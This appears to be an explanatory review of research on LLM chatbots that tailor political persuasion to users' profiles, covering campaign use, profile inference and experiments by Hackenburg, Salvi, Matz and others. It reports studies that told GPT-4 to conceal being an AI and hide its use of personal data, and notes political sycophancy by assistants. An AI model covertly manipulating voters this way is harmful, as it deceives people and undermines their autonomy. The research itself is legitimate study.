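# Political Persuasion by Chatbots Tailored to the User's Profile

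## How a chatbot fits a political message to a user

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it, and a chatbot is an LLM set up for conversation. A campaign, or anyone else with a cause, can instruct a chatbot to argue for a candidate or policy and give it information about the user. Tailoring, which many papers call personalization, means changing the content or style of a message to suit what the sender knows or guesses about the recipient. Microtargeting is the older political practice of using personal data to choose which message each person or small group receives.

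Campaigns already use chatbots to talk with voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The vendor, Convos, had trained the assistant on the voting history and policy positions of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, according to Deseret News (2026). In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of midterm campaigns were doing something similar, including that of a Democrat in West Virginia. Answering a voter's questions is the most basic form of tailoring. The practice that worries people is arguing one way to a churchgoer and another way to an atheist, and neither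 Wisconsin Public Radio nor Deseret News reports that the Wisconsin assistant did this.

### Microtargeting before chatbots

Political parties kept files on voters long before they could use chatbots to talk to them. By 2004 the US Democratic Party's Datamart database covered 166 million registered voters, and each entry could hold 200 to 400 items from public records and consumer data. Staff used files like this to help decide which voters got which letter or phone call.

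Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy founded in 2013, made tailored political messaging notorious. A quiz app collected data from its users and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million profiles in all, and the firm used this data in its work for the 2016 presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised a method of inferring a voter's personality from online behaviour and then writing messages aimed at that personality's weak points. The firm closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations. A British parliamentary committee concluded that targeting people through their fears and prejudices is more invasive than obviously false information.

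It is doubtful that any of this changed votes. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) write that the firm's claims were most likely exaggerated and that its real impact is hard to determine. They have much less doubt that personality can be inferred from online data, and cite a finding that a computer with 300 of a person's Facebook likes can judge that person's personality more accurately than a spouse can. The scandal gave good evidence that traits can be inferred, but not that they can be used to persuade.

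LLMs removed two obstacles to tailored persuasion, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* as the burden of profiling people and writing for each of them, and the lack of dialogue. Writing now costs almost nothing. Simchon and colleagues had two OpenAI models rephrase real Facebook political ads, with one version of each ad for people who seek out new experiences and another for people who prefer the familiar. A human copywriter could do the same for a few ads, but slowly.

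Dialogue may matter more than cost, though studies disagree on whether it makes an LLM more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that, among British adults, a conversation with an LLM was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from an LLM. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage in six-turn conversations with Americans about immigration and schools. Dialogue also differs from tailoring by profile, because a chatbot can answer a user's objections without knowing anything about the user beforehand.

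### From profile to message

Tailoring starts with a profile, which consists of the facts and guesses about a user that a system draws on. The simplest way to get one is to ask the user. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute did this for their 2024 paper *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, which much of the later debate refers back to. They collected ten attributes from each participant: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. They picked these partly because a campaign could find them in real voter databases.

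A campaign can also compile or buy its profiles. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) said in an interview with their institute that well-resourced campaigns already hold most of those attributes, plus voting and donation history. They added that consultancies and technology companies can provide estimates of personality, views on particular issues and browsing history.

A model can also guess a user's politics from what they write. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o people's Reddit comments on subjects other than politics and asked whether each writer was a Republican or a Democrat. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the model scored about 0.6 using a person's comments from a single forum, and 0.8 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses across forums. Ordinary voters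 may be harder to classify, because the people in the study had won steady approval for their comments in a partisan forum.

The last source is the assistant itself. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) points out that ChatGPT and Claude store details about a user's background and tailor their answers to those details. The assistants in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) could read a political identity from earlier turns of the same chat. An assistant may drift toward the politics it has inferred in a user without instructions from a campaign or anyone else, a tendency known as political sycophancy.

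The operator then combines the profile with a goal, usually in the system prompt. These are the instructions an operator gives a chatbot before the conversation, and the user normally does not see them. Hackenburg and Margetts divided the instructions into two parts. The system prompt, identical for everyone who received a tailored message, instructed GPT-4 to persuade and to let the person's attributes guide its arguments, tone and style. A second instruction, different for each participant, supplied the attributes and the position to argue for. They also instructed the model to hide that it was an AI and not to mention the personal details. They added these two rules because voters dislike microtargeting and distrust machine-written text, and they wanted to measure the largest effect they could.

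Besides using prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on persuasive conversations together with the profiles of the people in them. In another variant, a second model scored a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would best persuade that user.

The LLM then writes the message piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text already in front of the model, including the user's profile. In the prompted version, the word "retiree" makes some arguments, facts, examples and phrasings more likely than others because of associations in the training text, not because a table matches retirees to arguments. Those associations can be wrong. Hackenburg and Margetts warn that GPT-4 may misjudge what narrow groups think, or may treat a wide variety of Democrats as one typical Democrat and so write something that puts off the actual reader.

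In a conversation, the user's replies can correct such mistakes. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) had ten LLMs try to persuade simulated users, each played by another LLM using a profile the persuader could not see. When one character complained that protests block traffic and bother friends, the persuader switched from abstract principle to what protests achieve in practice, and the character reconsidered. Giving the persuader the full profile at the start raised persuasion scores by 18 percent on average, while an inaccurate profile made little difference. An LLM also did the scoring, and the check against human users involved only five people, so these figures are weak evidence about voters.

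Real exchanges also tend to be short. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, says that 5 to 10 percent of people answer and that 10 to 20 percent of those go on to ten or more texts. At those rates, between one in 200 and one in 50 recipients talk long enough for the profile to improve much. But NPR reports that the bots record what each voter wants and that campaigns use this information in later messages.

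### One fuel tax, two readers

In an invented example, a government proposes a new fuel tax of 10 cents a litre. Half the revenue goes back to residents in equal payments of $60 a year each, and the other half funds road repairs and bus services. A campaign wants support for the plan from a retired woman in a farming district, who uses 1,200 litres of fuel a year, and from a 26-year-old man who rents a flat in a city and uses 200.

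A generic message, written without information about the recipient, would probably list all the benefits: better roads, more buses, cleaner air and money back. The renter pays $20 in tax and receives $60, so a message tailored to him can open with the $40 he gains, move on to the night bus, and keep a brisk tone. The retiree pays $120 and receives $60, so her message might open with the county road that floods each spring and a bus to the regional hospital, mention the $60 without comparing it to the $120, and use a slower, more formal tone. Every sentence in both messages can be true, but they include different facts, and the retiree's message omits the one she might most want to know, that she loses $60 overall.

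So far the campaign has used demographic data on her age, location and housing. Such data is the cheapest to obtain but also the crudest, since many rural retirees hardly drive. The campaign could instead tailor the message to her personality. If she scores low on openness to experience, the trait Simchon and colleagues worked with, the message might present the tax as a way to maintain what earlier generations built. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) likewise had ChatGPT match messages to psychological profiles.

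Tailoring by stated opinion uses what the retiree says about the tax. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models each participant's initial level of agreement, from 0 to 100, and the reasons the participant had written down. If the retiree has written that governments always spend road money on something else, the chatbot can start with the clause that reserves the money for roads.

Revealed preferences are what a person's clicks, donations, past chats or other behavior suggest they care about, regardless of what they say when asked. For example, a voter may tell a pollster that the environment is her main concern, while her browsing is nearly all about hospital closures. A campaign that relies on her browsing will write to her about hospitals. A profile based on revealed preferences is also the kind she is least likely to know exists.

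A chatbot can use any of these profiles to change a message's content, its style, or both. Switching from the rebate to the hospital bus changes the content, while making the same case for the bus in a warmer voice changes the style. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment. Yazan and colleagues, for example, gave every participant the same counterarguments to an expert recommendation and varied only whether the chatbot explained them through the participant's own job or hobby and whether it sounded warm.

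When nobody enforces the separation, models may change the substance of a message less than one would expect. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 write generic and tailored messages, then mapped the texts by similarity of meaning. The full texts fell into distinct clusters, but one-sentence summaries of their core arguments overlapped heavily. The model had mostly made the same case in different words, which suggests that the fuel-tax example, with its two quite separate arguments, shows the most thorough kind of tailoring.

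### How an experiment isolates tailoring

To measure the effect of tailoring, researchers need to compare people who read a tailored message with similar people who didn't. Hackenburg and Margetts randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to four groups. One read no message, one read a generic message from GPT-4, one read a message tailored to their correct profile, and one read a message tailored to a false profile. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference in support beyond chance comes from what people read. Researchers report such differences in percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on a 0–100 scale, usually of agreement. A gain of 5 pp on an agreement scale means that average agreement was five points higher, not that 5 percent of people changed their vote.

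Comparing the generic message with the control measures the persuasive effect of the argument itself. Comparing the message tailored to the reader's correct profile with the generic one measures how much tailoring adds. Comparing it with a message tailored to a false profile tests whether accurate information about the reader matters, since the model was instructed to tailor both.

On support for NATO, the generic message persuaded people more than either tailored message did. Relative to the control group, it raised agreement by 8.37 pp, compared with 5.62 for the message written for the reader's correct profile and 0.96 for the one written for a false profile. The generic message is the right benchmark for tailoring because a campaign that doesn't tailor can still send its best general argument to everybody. Without that benchmark, a researcher would see only that the correct profile beat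 the false one by more than four points, and would report that tailoring works.

A tailored message should be compared with a generic one written by the same model, at the same length and with the same effort. LLMs make such a comparison easier. Argyle and colleagues point out that when human researchers customized messages by hand, they introduced delays and a social element that the generic version lacked. Even with LLMs, other differences can remain. Hackenburg and Margetts told only the tailoring model to conceal what it was doing, so their two kinds of message differ by slightly more than the profile.

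Tailoring depends on different people responding differently to the same message, which statisticians call treatment-effect heterogeneity. Suppose the road argument moves retirees by 6 percentage points and renters by 3, while the rebate argument moves retirees by 2 and renters by 8. With equal numbers of each, the best single message is the rebate, which averages 5 points. Matching each group to its better argument averages 7, so tailoring can add at most 2. If the rebate were the stronger argument for both groups, matching could add nothing, however good the data. A model that guesses the match wrongly can also do worse than the generic message, as happened with NATO.

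### Four views

Some researchers think tailoring makes chatbots much more persuasive, and cite Salvi and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had its opponent's personal data. Others think it adds little to a good general argument; Hackenburg and colleagues put the average gain at 0.43 percentage points. A third group objects that tailored persuasion wrongs voters however well it works, because it can amount to manipulation (influence that deceives or pressures people or bypasses their reasoning, though the definition is disputed). On this view, such manipulation damages epistemic autonomy, the ability to form beliefs by weighing reasons and evidence for oneself. Still others think tailoring can serve voters by answering the questions they actually have. Tom Carroll, co-founder of Convos, took this view when he told Deseret News that his company is "just as much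 a tool for the voter."

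## The case that tailoring makes chatbots more persuasive

A good canvasser sizes up the person at the door and switches arguments when one is going badly, but can only visit one household at a time. People who think tailoring greatly increases persuasion expect LLMs to do the same for every voter at once, and better. They argue that an LLM can infer a person's traits at almost no cost, adjust its case after each reply, and use personal data better than a human persuader can.

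Matz and colleagues argue that LLMs allow a company or campaign to automate the whole process of tailored persuasion. Algorithms could already estimate a person's psychological traits from credit card spending or smartphone sensor data, and LLMs can now write the messages. Matz and colleagues also suggest that LLMs may write better messages than people do, because people tend to produce the arguments that would persuade themselves, and they think algorithms don't have this bias.

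According to *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a review from November 2026, early experiments cast doubt on AI-driven microtargeting, but more recent findings support it more strongly. Hackenburg and Margetts, whose own study had not found gains from tailoring, wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they expected other studies to find them. Other recent papers are less favorable. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), for example, notes that large studies find little benefit from microtargeting over a strong generic prompt.

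### Inferring the profile

Good evidence supports the claim that users' traits are easy to infer. Besides the work by Lee and colleagues on guessing party from non-political Reddit comments, *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, on 1,384 X accounts. The models started from an account's name, looked up its posts, and estimated the owner's age, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation. GPT-4o estimated political orientation better than o3 did.

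Chat logs may reveal even more. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3 percent of the time. Real users may reveal different things about themselves.

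Models may also be better than people at profiling users. *IP-Dialog* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human annotators at inferring attributes from 100 dialogues, again synthetic. On 50 further questions about what a user with given attributes would prefer or decide, GPT-4o scored 81.8, Claude 76.4 and the human annotators 68.8. So an LLM can build a profile and draw sensible conclusions from it, but only an experiment with real people can show whether using the profile changes anyone's mind.

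### GPT-4 against human debaters

The best-known such experiment is by Salvi and colleagues. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and ran 600 short online debates. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant. The opponent either did or did not receive six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topic came from one of three groups, which the researchers had sorted by how strongly people feel about them. This 2×2×3 design gives twelve conditions, with 50 debates each.

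Salvi and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5. They then randomly assigned each participant a side to argue. Participants had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated the proposition again. The researchers counted movement toward the opponent's side as persuasion.

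They instructed the tailoring version of GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing. The full prompt appears in an earlier working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. The prompt marks political orientation as important, forbids GPT-4 to mention any of the traits or admit knowing them, and limits each turn to one or two sentences.

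The results compare each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

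The 81.2 percent increase in odds combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Dividing the odds ratio for tailored GPT-4 (1.81) by the one for untailored GPT-4 (1.22) isolates the effect of tailoring, which is about 1.49, or 49 percent higher odds. Salvi and colleagues report P = 0.04 for this comparison, which means that if tailoring did nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. Because this P value is so close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, the possible effects range from almost no gain to slightly more than a doubling of the odds.

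If 40 percent of people who debated a human ended up on the opponent's side, the same odds ratios would imply about 45 percent for untailored GPT-4 and 55 percent for tailored GPT-4. An effect of that size would matter a great deal if it held outside the experiment.

Salvi and colleagues also report that tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time, which doesn't mean that it changed 64.4 percent of minds. The figure is the 81.2 percent increase in odds converted to a probability (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644), and it excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive.

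In most kinds of debate, participants moved on average toward the side they had been assigned, since people who have just spent ten minutes arguing for a position tend to talk themselves into it. The working paper, which covers the first 820 participants, reports an average shift of 0.22 points away from the opponent after a debate with a human and 0.14 points toward the opponent after a debate with tailored GPT-4, the only kind of debate with an average shift in that direction. Part of GPT-4's effect was therefore to offset self-persuasion. A voter who gets a text from a campaign hasn't just argued for the other side, so the effect on that voter could be larger or smaller.

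Human debaters with the same six facts did no better than those without them, which is the main evidence that LLMs use personal data better than people do. However, the humans were at a disadvantage because they had to read the profile, decide how to use it and write their argument within the same few minutes. Salvi and colleagues list this time limit among the study's weaknesses.

Human writers seem to be at less of a disadvantage when they have more time. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, had people and GPT-4.5 write short donation appeals for cancer charities, some generic and some tailored to readers of a particular age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. Readers then divided a real bonus of 10 cents between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5's appeals raised slightly more money overall, but tailoring didn't help them significantly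 more than it helped the human writers' appeals in either of the two experiments.

The gain from tailoring was also inconsistent. In the first experiment, with 658 readers, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, they drew 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic appeals. Caffier and colleagues used the same LLM appeals in both experiments but replaced the human ones in the second, asking people to write for readers like themselves. The sums were tiny and the cause was not political, so this is only indirect evidence about campaigns.

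### Strong opinions, and what GPT-4 changed

Tailoring would matter most in politics if it worked on strongly held opinions. For the topics in their high-strength group, Salvi and colleagues estimate that tailored GPT-4 raised the odds of agreement by 64.2 percent relative to a human, but the confidence interval runs from −14.7 to +216.1 percent (P = 0.14). This group included only a third of the debates, too few to distinguish a strong effect from none. The analysis they originally registered, which left out the human debaters who had personal data, did find a significant effect across all three groups of topics.

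The researchers grouped topics by strength of opinion, which they measured by having 20 people rate each topic and calculating how far the ratings fell from neutral on average. This put abortion and the death penalty among the topics with the weakest opinions, and school uniforms and arts education among those with the strongest. The working paper reports that the groups correlated very poorly with how strongly the participants themselves felt. The result for high-strength topics is therefore weak evidence about whether tailoring works on the issues that divide voters most.

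It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Salvi and colleagues ran the debates through software that measures features such as analytical language, emotional tone, pronoun use and ease of reading. GPT-4 wrote quite differently from humans, with more logic and fewer personal stories, but its writing was almost the same with the data as without it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that tailoring changed which issues GPT-4 raised but not its style, though they call the mechanism "a very open question." Their explanation is plausible, since these word counts would miss a switch from, say, the cost of a policy to its fairness. But Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's tailored and generic messages mostly made the same core arguments, which is some evidence against it.

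Two other worries about the study matter less. Participants recognized GPT-4 as an AI in about three out of four debates, and people who thought they were facing an AI conceded more. When the researchers adjusted for this, the effect of tailored GPT-4 fell only from 81.2 to 70.2 percent. Human debaters may also have argued badly for positions they didn't believe in, but the effect was no smaller when the researchers looked only at human opponents who agreed with their assigned side. Both worries concern the comparison with humans. The comparison that isolates tailoring rests on only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4 and barely reaches statistical significance.

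Salvi and colleagues point out that they got this result with only six basic facts about each person and a very simple instruction. They expect personality traits, moral values or detailed behavioral data to produce stronger effects. Two research teams had already tried some of these.

### Matching a message to a personality

Both teams published in early 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Simchon and colleagues matched ads to readers' openness to experience. They ran four studies in Britain, with 440 participants in the first and about 800 in each of the others. In the first two, participants rated ten real political ads from Facebook. In the third and fourth, they rated versions of those ads that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had written for people high or low in openness.

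To measure how well an ad fitted a reader, Simchon and colleagues first used a language model to score each ad for its appeal to open people. They then computed

matching score = | z(reader's openness) − z(ad's openness) |

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. For a reader one standard deviation above average and an ad half a standard deviation below, the score is 1.5. Despite the name, a higher score means a worse match, and a perfect match scores 0.

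Ads that better matched a person's personality got slightly higher ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, each extra point of mismatch lowered an ad's rating by 0.07 in the first study and 0.08 in the second. The effect was weaker for the rewritten ads, at 0.01 for GPT-3, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and 0.03 for ChatGPT. The real ads may have shown a larger effect because they differed in subject as well as tone. People high in openness lean left on average, so some of the apparent match between personality and ad may have been political agreement. The two rewritten versions of an ad shared a subject, so they are the fairer test of tailoring.

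Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up. They simulated 100,000 readers and counted readers as persuaded if their rating passed the midpoint of 3. Going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match added 2,490 persuaded readers, and going from the worst match to the best added 11,405. They point out that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections.

The extrapolation doesn't support that comparison, because participants rated how persuasive an ad seemed and nobody measured whether it changed their views. A committed supporter may find an ad for her own party very persuasive even though it doesn't change her views. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings of this kind correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That link is real but loose, and it doesn't let anyone convert 2,490 higher ratings into a number of votes.

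Matz and colleagues' research was broader, with four studies, 1,788 participants and several psychological traits. Much of their material was consumer advertising for phones, sneakers and a weekend in Rome. For the political part, ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favor of climate action. Each appealed to one of the five "moral foundations" psychologists use to describe how people judge right and wrong: loyalty, care, fairness, purity and authority. The fairness speech, for example, focused on the harm climate change does to poor communities, and the loyalty speech on protecting the places people love.

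When 192 participants divided 100 points among the speeches, people who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the speech that matched, but there was no such pattern for care or purity. In a later study, 196 people said how much they would donate, up to $100, to a politician who gave each speech. For each standard deviation more liberal participants were, the amount they would give for the care and fairness speeches rose by about $2 relative to the other three. But when Matz and colleagues showed each of 320 people just one speech, as a real campaign would, people rated a matching speech higher but would not give significantly more money.

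Across all their studies, 30 of 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. That is far more than chance would produce, and good evidence that people prefer messages that fit them. It is weaker evidence that tailoring beats a good generic message, because most of the studies compared a matching message with one written for somebody else. A matching message can be more persuasive than a mismatched one but less persuasive than a generic one, as happened with NATO.

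Only the fourth study included generic messages, and it dealt with consumer products. Participants who read an ad written for their most pronounced personality trait said they would spend $117 more on the weekend in Rome than those who read a generic ad. There was no significant difference for sneakers. Participants did not have to pay the amounts they stated.

Both papers give some support to the idea that better models would be better at tailoring. When Simchon and colleagues used software to score the ads, GPT-3's ads for open readers differed from its ads for less open ones by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's. Matz and colleagues had hoped to tailor ads to a whole personality, but when they gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote one sentence for each trait, so they went back to using one trait per person. Newer models can probably combine traits more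 smoothly, although that alone doesn't show that their ads would persuade more people.

### Adapting during a conversation

The claim that chatbots become more persuasive by adjusting to each reply has the least evidence from real people. The most direct test is Ψ-Bench, in which Han and colleagues found that LLMs persuaded simulated users better when they had a correct profile. They also tested whether a persuader could instead rely on a profile that a second model guessed from the conversation so far.

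The persuader DeepSeek-v3.2 scored an average of 4.47 on a 9-point scale with no profile and 5.30 with the true one. With profiles guessed by a small model trained for the purpose, it scored 5.05, which is about 70 percent of the gain from the true profile. With a deliberately wrong profile, it scored only 4.56. With guessed profiles, a weaker persuader, Qwen3-8B, achieved less than a third of the gain it got from true ones, and it did worse with a wrong profile than with none.

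These averages favor the view that the improvement comes from accurate information about the user. In debates alone, though, the wrong profile improved DeepSeek-v3.2's scores about a third as much as the true one did, so some of the benefit may come from prompting a model to consider a particular listener, even the wrong one. When Han and colleagues extended the debates to six turns, the scores for how well the persuader tailored its arguments to the user leveled off before the scores for persuasion did. The later turns seem to have increased persuasion more by adding arguments than by tailoring them better.

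The main weakness of Ψ-Bench, beyond its use of simulated users, is that a single model, DeepSeek-v3.2, helped to create the profiles, played the users and scored the conversations. The results could therefore reflect that model's biases about what persuades people. When Han and colleagues tested whether the simulated users reacted to arguments as the original Reddit users had, the simulated users scored 66.9 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. Also, few of the scenarios were about elections. One sample debate, for example, is about whether wired computer mice are better than wireless ones.

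An October 2026 study with real readers produced results that fit poorly with the view that tailoring makes chatbots more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political and social issues. One group read neutral texts. The others read texts by GPT-4 or by one of three versions of a small open model, which the researchers had trained first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and then on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. All four models tailored their texts to the reader's demographics, political orientation and a personal value the reader had described.

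GPT-4's tailored texts moved readers no more than the neutral texts did. Dalmiere and colleagues chose issues on which Salvi and colleagues' participants had changed their minds most, and recruited enough people to detect an effect as large as the one Salvi's team reported. They write that they could not reproduce it. This might be because their participants read a fixed text for at least 45 seconds instead of debating, so GPT-4 couldn't respond to what they thought. The researchers also hadn't registered their plan in advance.

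The versions trained on persuasive arguments did much better, shifting opinions about three times as far as the neutral texts. The experiment can't show whether the readers' profiles contributed to this result, because it had no untailored version of any model. Supporters of tailoring might argue that a model trained to persuade makes better use of a profile, but the training may have taught the model to write better arguments for anyone, with the profiles contributing nothing.

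## The case that a strong general argument does most of the work

Many researchers think that a good argument usually moves voters in the same direction and by similar amounts, even when those voters disagree with each other. Suppose average support for a fuel tax is 30 out of 100 among rural retirees and 60 among young renters, and a well-sourced case for it moves them to 36 and 66. Support rises six points in both groups, and the gap between them stays the same. If other arguments also work about equally well on both groups, the best argument for one is the best for the other, and a campaign that has found it gains little from knowing who is reading.

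One explanation is that facts are mostly what persuade people, and that a relevant fact they didn't know influences almost anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which new information moved people's political views in the direction it supported, largely regardless of their starting beliefs or demographics.

### Fifty-nine experiments on campaign ads

Some of the best evidence for this view predates persuasive chatbots. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November that year, they recruited a new sample of Americans and randomly assigned each person to watch one or two campaign ads or a car insurance ad. Participants then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they would vote. This produced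 59 experiments with the same design.

On average, an ad moved the candidate's rating by 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

A small average can hide large effects that cancel out. If an ad gained five points among Democrats and lost five among Republicans, its average effect would be zero, but a campaign that could identify Democrats would gain a lot by showing it only to them. Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences among viewers, by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, and among ads, by tone, sponsor, target and timing. None of these made a large difference.

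However, the effects varied between experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points on the rating scale and 2 percentage points on vote intention. Both figures are small but larger than the average effects, so some ads may have worked several times as well as others. A campaign can use this variation without personal data by testing its ads and showing the best one to everybody.

Differences between viewers matter more for tailoring, and here the evidence is mixed. When the researchers split viewers by party and state, effects on candidate ratings varied by more than chance would explain, but effects on vote intention did not clearly do so (P = 0.096, corrected from 0.96 in a later *Errata* note). The clearest difference was among Democrats, who responded to pro-Democratic ads but not to pro-Republican ones, while Republicans responded about equally to both. Coppock and colleagues didn't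 measure personality or moral values, the traits that Simchon's and Matz's teams used for tailoring, so their results can't rule out gains from tailoring to those traits.

They also suggest why so many people came to believe in targeting. Each weekly experiment had only 1,000 or 2,000 participants, so the results varied a lot from week to week. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on candidate ratings, readers would have seen one ad that worked very well and three that badly backfired. Theorists would then have tried to explain what was special about those ads and audiences, even though chance could account for most of the difference. Salvi and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data is small enough to raise the same worry.

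### Correct profiles, false profiles and no profile

The 2016 ads were made for mass audiences, so they show how much people's responses vary but not what a message written for one reader can do. Hackenburg and Margetts tested that in the GPT-4 experiment described earlier, with 8,587 participants. Each message was about 200 words long and argued for a position on one of four issues. The table gives the gain in agreement over the control group, in percentage points:

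| Issue | No profile | Correct profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing stronger digital privacy rights | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the generic message did slightly better than the one written for the correct profile, but the gap could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23). That P value implies a 95 percent range for the effect of tailoring from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8. Tailoring could therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely, at least for short messages from GPT-4.

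The effect of tailoring differed greatly between issues, which the average doesn't show. On China and NATO, tailoring made the message significantly less persuasive. On digital privacy, the tailored message was more persuasive than the generic one, though not significantly. A message written for the wrong person did just as well, so accurate knowledge of the reader can't have been the reason. On renewable energy, support was already so high that no message had much effect.

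GPT-4 used between one and nine of the reader's attributes, and each additional one raised agreement by an estimated 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. No single attribute worked better than any other. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but they found no other differences between groups of readers.

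GPT-4 may have barely tailored its messages. To check this, the researchers asked participants what kind of person would find the message persuasive. Those who read a message written for their correct profile were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic message to say that this person would be "somewhat similar" to themselves. Readers therefore noticed the tailoring, but only slightly.

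Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their results. One is that the most persuasive case for a policy may come from the policy itself and depend little on the reader, which would support the view that a general argument accounts for most of the persuasive effect. The other two are the mistakes mentioned earlier. GPT-4 may misjudge what a group believes, or it may treat all the group's members alike because training on human feedback can favor the typical answer.

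If GPT-4's mistakes are to blame, a model that understands people better should gain more from a profile. Hackenburg and Margetts say their findings might be a lower bound on what LLMs can achieve with microtargeting.

### Immigration and schools

Kobi Hackenburg led the other LLM experiments in this section, but a separate team reached a similar result. In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion, except with people who had no leaning. For the tailored messages, it had the participant's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

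Persuasion moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message did about as well as the generic one. Participants' willingness to vote for a candidate who shared GPT-4's position followed the same pattern. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they might have missed a one-point gain from tailoring but would probably have detected a three-point gain.

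They also tried two kinds of six-turn conversation, and gave GPT-4 the participant's profile in both. In one, it argued directly and did no better than the single generic message. In the other, it used motivational interviewing, a counseling technique in which the interviewer asks questions and lets people talk themselves into a change. This was often the least effective approach, and on immigration it had no clear effect. They had told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments in these interviews, so the result fits the idea that people change their minds when they learn something.

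The main weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4's tailored and generic messages mostly made the same core arguments. The experiments therefore test rewording an argument for a particular reader more than choosing a different one. Argyle and colleagues also caution that tailoring to some harder-to-obtain fact about a person might work better than tailoring to demographics.

### Three ways to tailor, and a gain of 0.43 points

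These studies were large enough to rule out big gains from tailoring but not to detect small ones. Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments large enough to detect small gains, and *Science* published the results in December 2025. Their study, called the Levers study here, collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once. Each time, participants talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

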